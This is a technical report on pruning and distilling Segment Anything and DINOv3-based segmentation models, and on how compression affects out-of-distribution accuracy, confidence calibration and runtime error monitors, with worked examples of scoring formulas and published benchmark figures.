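# Compressing large image segmentation models: effects on out-of-distribution errors, calibration and safety monitors

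## Segmentation foundation models, compression and safety monitors

Image segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to an object or region. Driver-assistance systems use it to tell road from pavement, and radiotherapy departments use it to outline organs before planning a dose. Engineers have usually trained a separate network for each job. A segmentation foundation model is a single large network, trained on broad data, that can outline objects or regions in many kinds of image without retraining for each. The best-known examples are Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM).

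These networks are too large to run on much of the hardware where people want to use them, such as a car's onboard computer or a portable ultrasound machine. So engineers compress the original model into a smaller network, check that average accuracy on familiar images has barely changed, and install the compressed model in its place. Some systems add a safety monitor, a component that checks the model at run time and raises an alarm when an output should not be trusted. Compression can change both the masks and the signals that the monitor uses.

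### One image through a Segment Anything model

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) built the first SAM from an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. If a user clicks on a parked van in a street photograph resized to 1024×1024 pixels, the image encoder processes the photograph, the prompt encoder processes the click, and the mask decoder combines their outputs to predict a mask for the van.

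The image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them together. *Pruning of MedSAM's ViT-B Encoder Across Medical Imaging Modalities* (Alberts, 2026) describes the smaller "base" version. Its patches measure 16×16 pixels, so the photograph becomes a 64×64 grid of 4,096 patches, each represented by 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then update those numbers in sequence. Within each block, an attention unit mixes information between patches, and a small feed-forward network processes each patch on its own. The encoder outputs a 64×64 grid with 256 numbers at every position. These numbers are the features of the image, also called its embedding. They depend only on the photograph, not on the click, so the encoder runs once per image and the model can reuse the result for any number of clicks.

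The prompt encoder turns the click into a vector by adding a code for its position to a learned vector for its type. It encodes a box in much the same way, using the box's corners.

Over two layers of the mask decoder, the prompt vectors, the image features and a few extra vectors called output tokens update one another. The decoder then turns each mask token (one type of output token) into a small linear classifier and applies it at every location of the enlarged feature grid to get the probability that the location belongs to the object. The mask consists of the locations where this probability exceeds 0.5.

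A click on a van's door might mean the door or the whole van. Mintun and colleagues found that a model with only one output averages the valid answers into a mask that fits none of them. They therefore had the model produce three masks, which tend to correspond to a whole, a part and a subpart, and trained it only on the error of the best-fitting mask. To rank the masks, a further output token feeds a small network that estimates each mask's overlap with the true mask, called the predicted IoU (for intersection over union, defined below). They trained this network by penalising the squared difference between the estimated and actual overlap. *UncertainSAM* (2025) describes how the system, in use, keeps the mask with the highest score. Other papers, such as *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026), call this number a confidence score.

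Mintun and colleagues used SAM to generate most of its own training set, SA-1B, which holds 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. They filtered the masks for quality by discarding any with a predicted IoU below 88 out of 100, and any whose shape changed noticeably when they raised or lowered the probability cut-off. Both checks work only if the scores track real quality, which training doesn't guarantee on images unlike the training set.

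The encoder does nearly all of the computation. The decoder needs less than 1% as much, according to Mintun and colleagues, and *MobileSAMv2* (2023) reports about 450 milliseconds for the encoder and about 4 for decoding a single click. For MedSAM, a version of SAM fine-tuned on roughly 1.57 million pairs of medical images and masks, Alberts calculates that the encoder holds 95.66% of the model's 93.74 million parameters and needs about 966 billion arithmetic operations per image. He derived the operation count from the layer sizes rather than measuring it on a device. Compression work targets the encoder because the rest of the model holds less than a twentieth of the parameters.

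Developers who slim or replace the encoder often keep the old decoder, so the new encoder must still output a 64×64×256 feature grid. The mask and the predicted IoU then both depend on features that differ, a little or a lot, from those the decoder was trained on.

### Later versions, and encoders with a segmentation head

SAM 2 added support for video. It replaced the plain transformer with a hierarchical encoder named Hiera and added a memory that keeps track of each object from frame to frame (*SAM+D*, 2026). SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase or an example image and returns every matching object. Meta released the current version, SAM 3.1, in March 2026 as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3, and describes it as faster at tracking several objects at once (*SAM 3.1*, 2026). Older versions remain in use. For example, *Domain Adaptation of SAM 2.1 for Building-Component Segmentation in Image-Based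 3D Reconstruction* (2026) starts from SAM 2.1.

As the SAM family has grown, heavy computation has spread to more parts of the model. Zeng, Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *EfficientSAM3*, locate it in SAM 3's shared encoder and its attention over stored video frames. SAM 3 also computes confidence differently from the first SAM. It multiplies an estimate of whether the requested concept is in the image at all by a score for the individual detection, so a monitor designed around SAM's predicted IoU would need to be adapted. The efficient still-image models that Zeng and colleagues list all descend from the first SAM, so evidence about them may not transfer to SAM 3.

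The other common design joins a general-purpose encoder to a separate segmentation head. The usual encoders are Meta's DINOv2 and the current version, DINOv3. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes training the encoder by self-supervision, which requires no human labels. The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images, according to The Decoder's *Meta makes its state-of-the-art DINOv3 image analysis model available for commercial projects*. The encoder produces features for each image patch, and the user trains a head on top. The simplest head is a single linear layer that converts each patch's features into class scores. Meta also offers smaller encoders for use on devices, according to its *Introducing DINOv3*.

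An encoder with such a head needs no prompt and assigns every pixel a class, such as "road" or "tumour", whereas SAM and SAM 2 return masks without class names. The head gives a probability for each pixel but, unlike SAM and SAM 2, no separate estimate of the quality of the whole mask. Accuracy figures for the two designs are hard to compare because testers commonly give SAM a click taken from the true mask, while the other design gets no such hint.

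### Three ways to shrink a network

Pruning removes weights, or whole units such as attention heads and neurons, from a trained network. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or features of a large one, the teacher. Quantisation stores a network's numbers at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. This report focuses on pruning and distillation, but engineers often add quantisation, so a deployed model may be affected by more than one method.

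### Measuring a mask

Two measures of overlap dominate the literature. Write P for the set of pixels in the predicted mask and G for the set in the true one:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Dice = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

IoU and Dice both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). If two masks cover 100 pixels each and share 80, their union is 120 pixels, so IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, while Dice is 160/200, or 0.80. Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it's higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they're equal. Comparing losses between papers therefore requires knowing which metric each one reports. When an image contains no target and the model predicts none, the Dice formula gives zero divided by zero. Some evaluators count that as a perfect score, while Alberts leaves empty masks out of his averages.

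Overlap scores are a poor measure of how accurately a model outlines a large object. Boundary F1 compares only the contours. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted contour points within a chosen tolerance of the true contour, and recall, the share of true contour points within that tolerance of the predicted contour. HD95 is the 95th percentile of the distances from every point on each contour to the nearest point on the other, in pixels or millimetres. Some software pools the distances from both directions, and some takes the larger of the two percentiles. Lower values are better, and using the 95th percentile instead of the maximum keeps a few stray pixels from determining the result.

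If a round organ has a radius of 100 pixels and the predicted mask is 2 pixels too small all the way round, IoU is 0.96 and Dice is 0.98, which most readers would call excellent. HD95 is 2 pixels. Boundary F1 is 0 at a tolerance of 1 pixel and 1 at a tolerance of 3 pixels, so a boundary score means little without its tolerance.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong masks

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model processes in use and those used to train it. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds. In covariate shift, the objects are the same but their appearance changes, as when fog settles on a clear street. In semantic shift, the content changes, as when a crate has fallen onto the road and the training images contained no such object. On a chest X-ray, extra noise from an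 older machine would be covariate shift, and an implant of a type absent from the training images would be semantic shift. The two can occur together.

Training on a broad range of images leaves fewer images out of distribution, but it doesn't eliminate them. Meta acknowledges that SAM 3 has trouble with specialist concepts such as "platelet" in medical and scientific images. Developers also prune or distil a model with a particular set of images, often far smaller than the original training set. A scene can therefore resemble images in the original training set but none of those used for compression.

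An out-of-distribution (OOD) error is a wrong segmentation of an image that differs from the training images. OOD detection means recognising that an image differs from the training images, whether or not the model segments it correctly. For example, the model may still outline the road perfectly on the foggy street, but a detector that flags the fog is still correct.

Alberts ran the uncompressed MedSAM on a set of heart scans and obtained a median Dice of 96% for the left ventricle but only 32% for the heart muscle (myocardium). Fine-tuning raised the muscle score to almost 90%, so the model could learn to segment it. A detector that uses only the image gives each scan one score, whichever structure the user asks for, so it cannot warn about a request for the muscle while passing a request for the ventricle.

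### Safety monitors

A monitor turns some signal into a suspicion score and compares the score with a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in where the signal comes from.

The kind of monitor that needs the least computation uses the model's output scores. It might raise an alarm when predicted IoU drops below 0.7, for example, or when many pixel probabilities are close to 0.5. A second kind stores a summary of the encoder's internal features on the training images, perhaps just their average, and measures how far a new image's features are from it. A third kind passes the input image through a separate model and doesn't use the segmentation network. Keser and colleagues built monitors of this kind for driving. They used image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 to extract features from the training images in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They then modelled those features and scored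 new images by their similarity to that model, using a few familiar and unfamiliar examples to set the threshold.

The response to an alarm depends on the setting. A car can slow down, rely on other sensors or hand control back to the driver. A hospital can send the scan to a radiologist, or to the original model on a server. Keser and colleagues tested the simplest response, dropping the flagged images. They found that conventional segmentation networks did better on the remaining images as the filter grew stricter, but the dropped images were left without masks.

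Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A bad case may be an unfamiliar image or a wrong mask, and a monitor with an excellent AUROC for detecting fog can have a mediocre one for detecting wrong masks.

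AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the monitor catches 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class is positive. Keser and colleagues treat the familiar images as positive, so an FPR95 of 30% means that the monitor accepts 30% of unfamiliar images as familiar, which is a safety problem. When the bad cases are the positive class, the same figure means false alarms on 30% of the good ones, which is mostly a nuisance.

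### What an unchanged average can hide

A compressed model is usually judged acceptable by its mean IoU or Dice on familiar images, but a mean can hide a large loss on one dataset. Mintun and colleagues average SAM's main score over 23 datasets, from driving scenes to X-rays of baggage. A compressed model could lose 0.22 of IoU on one of them and gain 0.01 on each of the others, and the average would not change. Compression has also had uneven effects in practice. When Alberts removed 91.7% of the prunable weights in MedSAM's encoder, the change in Dice ranged from a gain of 3.08 points on one structure to a loss of 8.60 on another.

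A compressed model may match the original's score on every dataset and still make errors on different images or draw looser outlines around large objects. Its predicted IoU may stay high for masks that have got worse, which is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Its features may have shifted away from the stored summary that a monitor compares them with, so that the monitor flags familiar images or misses unfamiliar ones. A monitor with its own encoder receives the same signal as before, but if engineers chose its threshold using the original model's mistakes, that threshold is now applied to a model that makes different ones.

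## How pruning removes parts of a segmentation model

To prune a trained network, an engineer first chooses the kind of part to remove, such as weights, neurons or attention heads. The engineer then scores each part's importance using a set of images (the scoring images), removes the lowest-scoring parts, and retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy. Many methods repeat the scoring, removal and retraining until the network is small enough.

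*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) applied this idea to individual weights in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGGNet. It cut the number of connections by a factor of 9 to 13 with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) pruned classifiers in smaller steps. On ImageNet, they averaged each filter's score over 30 batches of 256 images (a filter is a convolutional network's equivalent of a neuron). They removed about 2% of the filters, kept training, and scored the remaining filters again, because a filter's contribution changes as others are removed. On the classifier ResNet-101, they removed 30% of the parameters and 40% of the arithmetic, and accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points.

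### Zeroed weights and smaller matrices

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero regardless of their position. The weight matrices keep their shape, so ordinary hardware still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. Structured pruning removes whole units and shrinks the matrices, which saves computation.

Alberts applied both kinds of pruning to MedSAM. He could set 72.49% of the encoder's prunable weights to zero and keep accuracy close to the baseline, but this did not reduce computation. The 91.7% cut mentioned earlier, which affected Dice unevenly, came from removing whole heads and neurons. It reduced the encoder's computation from 966 billion to 81 billion operations per image and left the whole model with 15.82 million parameters, about a sixth of the original.

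Each attention head in this encoder has 64 rows in each of three matrices, called query, key and value, and 64 columns in the matrix that recombines the heads. Each of these rows and columns holds 768 weights, so deleting one head removes 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights. A neuron in the feed-forward network has one row in the first matrix and one column in the second, for a total of 1,536 weights.

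Neither deletion shortens the vector of 768 numbers per patch that passes from block to block. Each block adds its result to this vector, so the length must be the same in every block, and Alberts did not change it. To shorten the vector, an engineer has to delete the same positions in every block at once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression*, call such positions coupled channels. Their algorithm finds them by tracing the connections between layers, then scores each coupled set as a whole.

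Unstructured pruning can save time with special software. GPUs are fast because they process matrices in regular tiles, and scattered non-zero weights break up the tiles, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains. GPU routines for sparse matrices exist, but *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of them suit scientific problems in which over 99% of the entries are zero. At moderate sparsity, storing the positions of the non-zero weights can use up most of the memory saved. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) presents SNACK, which it describes as the first truly sparse building block for the PyTorch library on standard GPUs. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) found that support in common deployment formats was still limited. For most engineers, a MedSAM with 72% of its weights set to zero would therefore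 run no faster than the original.

### Scoring the parts

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The most direct way to score a weight is to set it to zero, measure how much the loss rises, and then restore the weight. MedSAM's encoder has about 85 million prunable weights, so this would take about 85 million tests. Practical scoring methods therefore estimate the rise in loss instead.

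The cheapest estimate is the weight's magnitude:

magnitude score = |w|

The magnitude of a whole unit is usually calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Calculating it requires no images, but using it to choose what to prune rests on the assumption that small weights matter little. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) points out that a small weight can have a large effect through its interactions with others. Molchanov and colleagues also found that the filters selected for removal by magnitude differ significantly from those whose removal does the least harm.

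First-order Taylor importance uses the gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so a straight-line estimate of the change in loss is −g·w. The score is the size of that change:

Taylor score = |g·w|

Some Taylor scores estimate the effect of removing a weight by squaring the product of the weight and its gradient. Standard training software computes the gradients for all the weights together, so scoring them takes little more computation than a training step. On ImageNet classifiers, Molchanov and colleagues measured a rank correlation above 93% between their Taylor scores and the effect of removing each filter.

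A straight line can be badly wrong when the loss curves, and a second-order estimate adds a term for the curvature H:

change in loss ≈ −g·w + ½·H·w²

In a fully trained network the average gradient is close to zero, so many methods drop the first term. Curvature is expensive to compute, and Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, replaced it with the average squared gradient, an estimate of a quantity called Fisher information. With N scoring images, and gₙ for the gradient on image n, this gives

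Fisher score = (w² / 2N) · (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²)

The replacement is accurate when the network's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Liu and colleagues score a whole channel by multiplying its output by a switch set to 1 and using the gradient with respect to that switch, so w in the formula becomes 1.

The scores can rank weights differently even in a tiny network. For example, an engineer might have to remove one of three weights, each with a curvature of 0.2.

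| Weight | w | g | Magnitude | Taylor score | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

Magnitude pruning removes B, the smallest weight. The Taylor score removes A, the largest, because small changes in it barely affect the loss. But removing A is a large change, and the second-order estimate, which includes curvature, shows that this would increase the loss more than removing B, so it removes B.

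Implementations also average over images differently. Suppose g·w is +0.4 on one image and −0.4 on another. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, take the absolute value for each image before averaging, which would give the weight a score of 0.4. The version in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) averages first, which would give a score of 0 even though the weight affects both images.

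### SlimSAM

In *SlimSAM*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2023) pruned the image encoder of SAM-B, the base version of the first SAM, and kept the original prompt encoder and mask decoder. They used 10,000 images from SA-1B, about 0.1% of the collection, without their masks. The whole process ran on a single GPU.

They separated two sets of dimensions. The embedding dimensions are the numbers that pass from block to block, and the bottleneck dimensions are the ones inside each block: the attention unit's query, key and value features and the hidden neurons of the feed-forward network. Pruning both at once would leave no layer with the same width as in the original model, and a feature-by-feature comparison with the original would be impossible. Chen and colleagues therefore alternated:

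1. They pruned the embedding dimensions, to the same width in every block.
2. They retrained the encoder by distillation, with the original encoder as teacher. The bottleneck features still had their original widths, so the loss could compare them directly. For the first 10 passes through the images, half of the loss came from the bottleneck features and half from the final feature grid. After that, only the final grid counted.
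3. They pruned the bottleneck dimensions. These are independent from block to block, so one ranking covered the whole encoder and some blocks lost more than others.
4. They retrained again. The embedding dimensions now matched those of the half-pruned encoder from step 2, which served as the main teacher at first. Over 10 passes the loss shifted to the original encoder's final grid.

To choose what to prune, they modified the Taylor score. The ordinary score measures the effect on a loss computed from labelled masks, whereas their retraining minimised the difference between the pruned encoder's features and the original's. They wanted to prune and retrain for the same goal. But before pruning the two sets of features are identical, so the difference is zero, its gradient is zero, and every weight scores zero. Their fix was to add a little random noise ε, with a standard deviation of 0.01,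 to the target features t:

disturbed Taylor score = |w · ∂L(x, t + ε)/∂w|

Here L is the loss and x is the image. If L is the squared error of a single feature f, the gradient is −2ε·∂f/∂w. The score is therefore high for weights that strongly affect the encoder's features on the scoring images, whether or not those features matter for the mask.

The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, of versions of SAM-B that Chen and colleagues pruned in different ways and retrained for the same length of time. They prompted each model with a single point. Unpruned SAM-B scores 73.37.

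| Method | 50% pruned | 77% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 71.03 | 62.58 |
| Magnitude | 69.96 | 61.60 |
| Second-order | 71.01 | 63.56 |
| First-order Taylor | 71.15 | 64.26 |
| SlimSAM | 72.33 | 67.40 |

The percentages refer to groups of channels. The parameter count falls faster, from 93 million to 26 million and 9.1 million, because a matrix that loses half its rows and half its columns keeps only a quarter of its entries. The abstract's figure of 1.4% of the original's parameters compares SlimSAM with SAM-H, the largest version. SlimSAM has about 10% of the parameters of SAM-B, the model that Chen and colleagues pruned. The 77% version needs a sixteenth of SAM-B's arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues' timings imply that it runs only about twice as fast. Liu and colleagues had already found that speed on a GPU depends more on the size of the feature maps a network produces than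 on its operation count.

In shorter training runs at 77% pruning, replacing the ordinary Taylor score with the disturbed score raised mean IoU from 63.63% to 64.48%. Matching intermediate features added 1.22 points in the first retraining and 0.57 in the second. The gain from alternating is less certain because it is given as 3.9 points in the text but works out to about 2.2 from the ablation table. At 50% pruning, alternating added only about half a point.

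Pruning at random beat pruning by magnitude at both ratios, and at 50% it came within 0.12 points of pruning by Taylor score. The original weights still matter, because a network of the same shape scored below 2% when Chen and colleagues gave it random starting weights and the same training. A likely explanation for the strong random result is that retraining hid the differences between the pruning methods. Theis and colleagues warn that retraining can mask a poor pruning method, so they also compared methods without it.

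SlimSAM was retrained and tested on images from SA-1B, so none of these figures measure its performance under distribution shift. Few other studies have pruned SAM. *POP* (2026) removed 20% of the encoder's structure and compared its method with random pruning because it found no established structured pruning method for SAM. *SparseSAM* (2026) criticizes existing methods of pruning the encoder's feed-forward layers for needing compute-intensive retraining or distillation.

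### Cases missing from the scoring images

Taylor and Fisher scores are averages over the scoring images. If a unit has no effect on the loss for any of those images, its gradient is zero on all of them, so its score is also zero. A unit that matters only for images outside the scoring set therefore gets the same score as a useless unit.

Suppose unit R matters in only 1 image in 1,000, perhaps because it helps to separate a wheelchair from the person in it. Removing R raises the loss by 3 on those images and has no effect on the rest, so the average increase is 0.003. Removing another unit, C, raises the loss by 0.001 on every image. Measured by the average increase in loss, R is three times as important as C.

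The engineer draws 100 scoring images at random. The chance that none of them needs R is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If none does, R scores 0 and C scores 0.001, so the engineer prunes R first. If one image needs R, R scores 3/100 = 0.03, ten times its true average, and the engineer keeps R. The engineer would need about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one that needs R.

Using more scoring images solves only part of the problem. If removing C raised the loss by 0.01 on every image, R would still rank below C even with a perfectly representative scoring set. The engineer would then minimise the average loss but produce a model that fails on 1 image in 1,000. One response is to change the score. *MedCore* (Zhang, Xiang and You, 2026), for example, gives extra weight to mask boundaries and to units whose importance varies between datasets. Such a score still can't protect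 a unit needed only for a kind of image that none of the datasets contains. If every scoring image shows a clear street, adding more images of clear streets won't show which units the model needs in fog.

Magnitude pruning avoids scoring images, but data can still decide what goes. Before pruning MedSAM, Alberts fine-tuned it with a penalty that moved each prunable weight a fixed distance τ towards zero after every training step:

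new w = sign(w) · max(|w| − τ, 0)

A weight stays away from zero only if the training images keep producing updates that counteract its shrinkage. A weight that matters only for cases absent from those images gets no such updates, so it shrinks to zero.

Real networks are more complicated than the example with R and C. A unit that helps with rare images often affects the output on common ones too, which raises its score, and several units may do overlapping work. The scores still don't protect accuracy on kinds of images absent from the data used to compute them. How much accuracy a compressed model loses on those images has to be measured.

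Retraining can also miss rare cases, because it adjusts weights only in response to errors on its own images. Chen and colleagues' 10,000 images would include about ten examples of a case that occurs once in 1,000 images, and would have about a 90% chance of including no examples of a case that occurs once in 100,000. Retraining may still help with a missing case if that case depends on features that also matter for common images, but the loss does not measure whether performance on it improves.

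The choice of retraining images matters more when more of the model is pruned. When Chen and colleagues cut the number of retraining images from 10,000 to 2,000 and kept the number of training steps the same, the model pruned by 50% lost 2.5 points of mean IoU and the model pruned by 77% lost 5.7. They measured both losses on SA-1B, so even the 2,000 retraining images were of the same kind as the test images.

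Pruned networks don't always do worse on new data. Theis and colleagues trained and pruned gaze-prediction networks, which estimate where people will look in an image, and tested them on a different dataset. Even heavily pruned versions appeared to do as well as or better than the large model they had learned from. Gaze prediction is a narrower task than segmenting anything a user clicks on, so a SAM encoder may tolerate less pruning. A network's prune potential, the share of weights it can lose before its error rises, has to be measured separately for each kind of image.

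## How distillation trains a smaller segmentation model

Distillation trains a separate, smaller network, the student, to imitate the original network, the teacher, rather than cutting down the original. The student trains on a set of images called the transfer set. The teacher supplies the targets, so these images need no human labels. The student can also have a different architecture, such as one that suits the chip in a particular phone.

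### What the student copies

The oldest approach is to copy the teacher's outputs. A segmentation head gives every pixel a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the standard loss for image classifiers, which engineers can apply to a segmentation head pixel by pixel. If t and s are the teacher's and student's logits, then

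p_j = exp(t_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(t_k/τ)

q_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

output loss = −τ² · Σ_j p_j · log q_j

The temperature τ sets how much the less likely classes count in training. Suppose the teacher's logits for road, pavement and grass are 4, 2 and 0. At τ = 1 its probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at τ = 4 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The higher temperature puts more weight on the teacher's ranking of pavement above grass. At very high temperatures every class counts equally, which is a poor use of a small student's limited capacity.

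Another option is to copy the encoder's features:

feature loss = average of (F_teacher − F_student)²

For the first SAM, the loss averages the error over all 64×64×256 numbers in the feature grid. It doesn't use the mask decoder, so an error in a feature that barely affects any mask counts as much as an equally large error that moves a mask's outline.

The third approach runs both models from image and prompt to mask and compares the masks. This penalises feature errors that change the mask, but only for prompts used in training.

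### MobileSAM: copying the encoder

In *Faster Segment Anything*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) replaced the 632-million-parameter encoder of SAM-H with a TinyViT, a 5.78-million-parameter network that combines convolutions with transformer blocks. They kept SAM's prompt encoder and mask decoder, and the whole model, MobileSAM, has 9.66 million parameters. Encoding an image took 8 milliseconds instead of 452.

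"Faster Segment Anything", the paper that introduced MobileSAM, reports that a small encoder was hard to train through the decoder, even with the decoder frozen, because the randomly chosen prompts kept changing the task. The student was therefore trained only to match the teacher's features, using 1% of SA-1B, or about 110,000 images. The teacher's features were computed once and saved, and the student was then trained on a single GPU in less than a day.

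Zhang and colleagues describe MobileSAM as performing on par with the original model, SAM-H. They compared the two models' masks for the same prompts, treating SAM-H's masks as the truth, and found a mean IoU of about 0.73. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, since a click on a van's door could produce the door from one model and the whole van from the other. In the same paper, SAM-B, which Meta trained on SA-1B's masks without copying SAM-H's features, scored 0.72 against SAM-H on 200 samples. By this measure, MobileSAM is about as close to its teacher as a separately trained model from the same family. That is impressive for an encoder with a fifteenth of SAM-B's parameters, but MobileSAM's masks still differ substantially from its teacher's. Zhang and colleagues reported no accuracy against human-drawn masks and no test on shifted images.

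### EfficientSAM: reconstructing hidden features

*EfficientSAM* (Xiong, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2023) made the feature-copying task harder by hiding 75% of the patches in each of 1.2 million ImageNet images. The student encoder processed only the visible patches, and a temporary decoder filled in features for the hidden ones. The loss compared the completed grid of features with SAM-H's features for the full image, so the student had to learn to infer hidden content from its surroundings.

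After 400 passes through ImageNet, Xiong and colleagues discarded the temporary decoder, attached SAM's mask decoder to the encoder, and trained both for five passes on all of SA-1B. The larger version, EfficientSAM-S, is about a twentieth of SAM's size. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, its average precision (AP), which rewards finding objects and masking them accurately, was 44.4, against 46.5 for SAM. The other test sets they list, including LVIS and ADE20K, also contain ordinary photographs, and none tests the effects of weather, noise or other controlled shifts.

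### EdgeSAM: prompts inside the training loop

The weakness of MobileSAM's recipe, according to *TinySAM* (2023), is that the student gets no guidance about masks from either the teacher or labelled data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *EdgeSAM*, addressed this by adding the decoder and its prompts to the training. Their encoder is a purely convolutional network, because phone chips run convolutions faster than transformers. On an iPhone 14 the model handles 38.7 images a second, against 4.9 for MobileSAM. They also used 1% of SA-1B, and trained in two stages:

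1. They trained the encoder on the feature loss for 10 passes.
2. They then trained the encoder and decoder together for 5 passes. For each object, both models received the same box or point, and the loss compared the student's masks with the teacher's. The training program next placed a new point where the two masks disagreed. A positive point marked an area the student had missed, and a negative point marked an area it had wrongly included. Both models decoded again with the extra point, and the second error was added to the first.

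The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, that Zhou and colleagues measured when the prompt was a perfectly accurate box or a single point at the object's centre. SA-1K is a set of 1,000 SA-1B images excluded from the students' training. LVIS labels many more kinds of object than COCO. Parameter counts, in millions, cover the whole model.

| Model | Parameters | SA-1K box | SA-1K point | COCO box | COCO point | LVIS box | LVIS point |
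|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-H | 641.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 53.6 | 77.8 | 60.5 |
| MobileSAM | 9.8 | 82.0 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 50.9 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| EfficientSAM-Ti | 9.8 | – | – | 75.2 | 49.8 | 74.6 | 56.4 |
| EdgeSAM | 9.6 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 48.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |

The gap between EdgeSAM and SAM depends heavily on the prompt. EdgeSAM scores 0.6 points lower on COCO when given a perfect box, but 9 points lower on SA-1K when the prompt is a single point. The SA-1K comparison favours SAM somewhat, because SA-1K is drawn from SA-1B, and SAM generated most of the masks in that dataset. When a separate detector supplied the boxes on COCO, EdgeSAM's AP was 42.2 and SAM's was 46.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training EdgeSAM only on accurate boxes may explain part of that gap.

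Compared with copying features alone, adding the second stage without corrective points raised accuracy on SA-1K after one click from 64.6 to 67.4, but lowered accuracy after two further clicks from 76.2 to 72.4. Training on single prompts without corrections had made the model worse at using corrections. When the second stage included corrective points, accuracy after two further clicks rose to 79.0.

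Two details of the training matter for safety monitors. The mask loss used the teacher's masks after thresholding, so a pixel to which the teacher gave a probability of 0.51 had the same target as one at 0.99, and the student was not trained to copy the teacher's uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues also tried training the student to match the teacher's confidence score, its predicted IoU, but mask accuracy with boxes dropped from 83.1 to 82.5 and they left that term out. The final training therefore changed the decoder without any target for its predicted IoU. Their accuracy figures would not reveal a problem with this score, because they always evaluated the student's first mask and did not use the score to choose one.

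Their measured tests cover SA-1K, COCO and LVIS. A demonstration video includes night-time scenes, but they give no scores for them.

### EfficientSAM3: encoder, memory, then the whole task

A smaller encoder deals with only part of SAM 3's computation, so the recipe by Zeng and colleagues has three stages:

1. An EdgeSAM-style stage trains the new encoder on SA-1B, with both feature and mask losses. There are nine student encoders, from 0.7 million to 21 million parameters.
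2. With the encoder frozen, the second stage replaces SAM 3's memory of past frames with a module that compresses it into 128 vectors. Some vectors summarise the whole frame and others summarise small windows, which preserves the layout. Training uses clips of 4 to 8 frames from SA-V, the video collection made for SAM 2. The student learns to match the teacher's masks and, where available, the scores for whether an object is present.
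3. The last stage uses SA-Co, SAM 3's own training data, with short phrases and example images as prompts. It includes phrases for similar but absent concepts. Although the stage is called end-to-end, the encoder stays frozen by default, and only the memory and mask decoder change.

Copying the presence scores gives the student a training target for its confidence, which EdgeSAM lacks. Whether this works is unknown, because the November 2025 version of the paper reports no accuracy figures and no tests on shifted data. *MobileSAM2* (Jiang, 2026) continues work on the previous generation by distilling SAM 2 into lightweight models for images and video.

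### A student for one pig pen

The four models above are meant for general use, but Yang and Hostens (2026) built one only to track individual pigs from an overhead camera (*Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring*). They replaced SAM 3's 446-million-parameter encoder with a 40.66-million-parameter student and kept the rest of SAM 3. This reduced the complete system from 466 million parameters to 60 million.

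Their loss compares the student's features with the teacher's using four terms. The two largest match the direction of the feature vectors, one over the whole map and the other at each position. The third matches the mean and spread of each channel, and the fourth, a small term, is the squared difference. In pilot runs with more weight on the third term, the student matched the spread of the teacher's features but not their direction.

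The transfer set was 2,400 frames from four clips, all showing the same eight pigs in the same pen, filmed by one camera over six weeks. On four other clips from that pen, tracking accuracy (MOTA, which deducts missed animals, false detections and swapped identities) fell from 93.97% to 92.29%. Peak memory fell from 19.52 GB to 6.49 GB, but the time per frame fell by only 24% because most of the computation was in parts of SAM 3 that the researchers had not replaced. They calculated that the full system would fit on a small 16 GB computer suitable for a barn, but had not yet run it on one.

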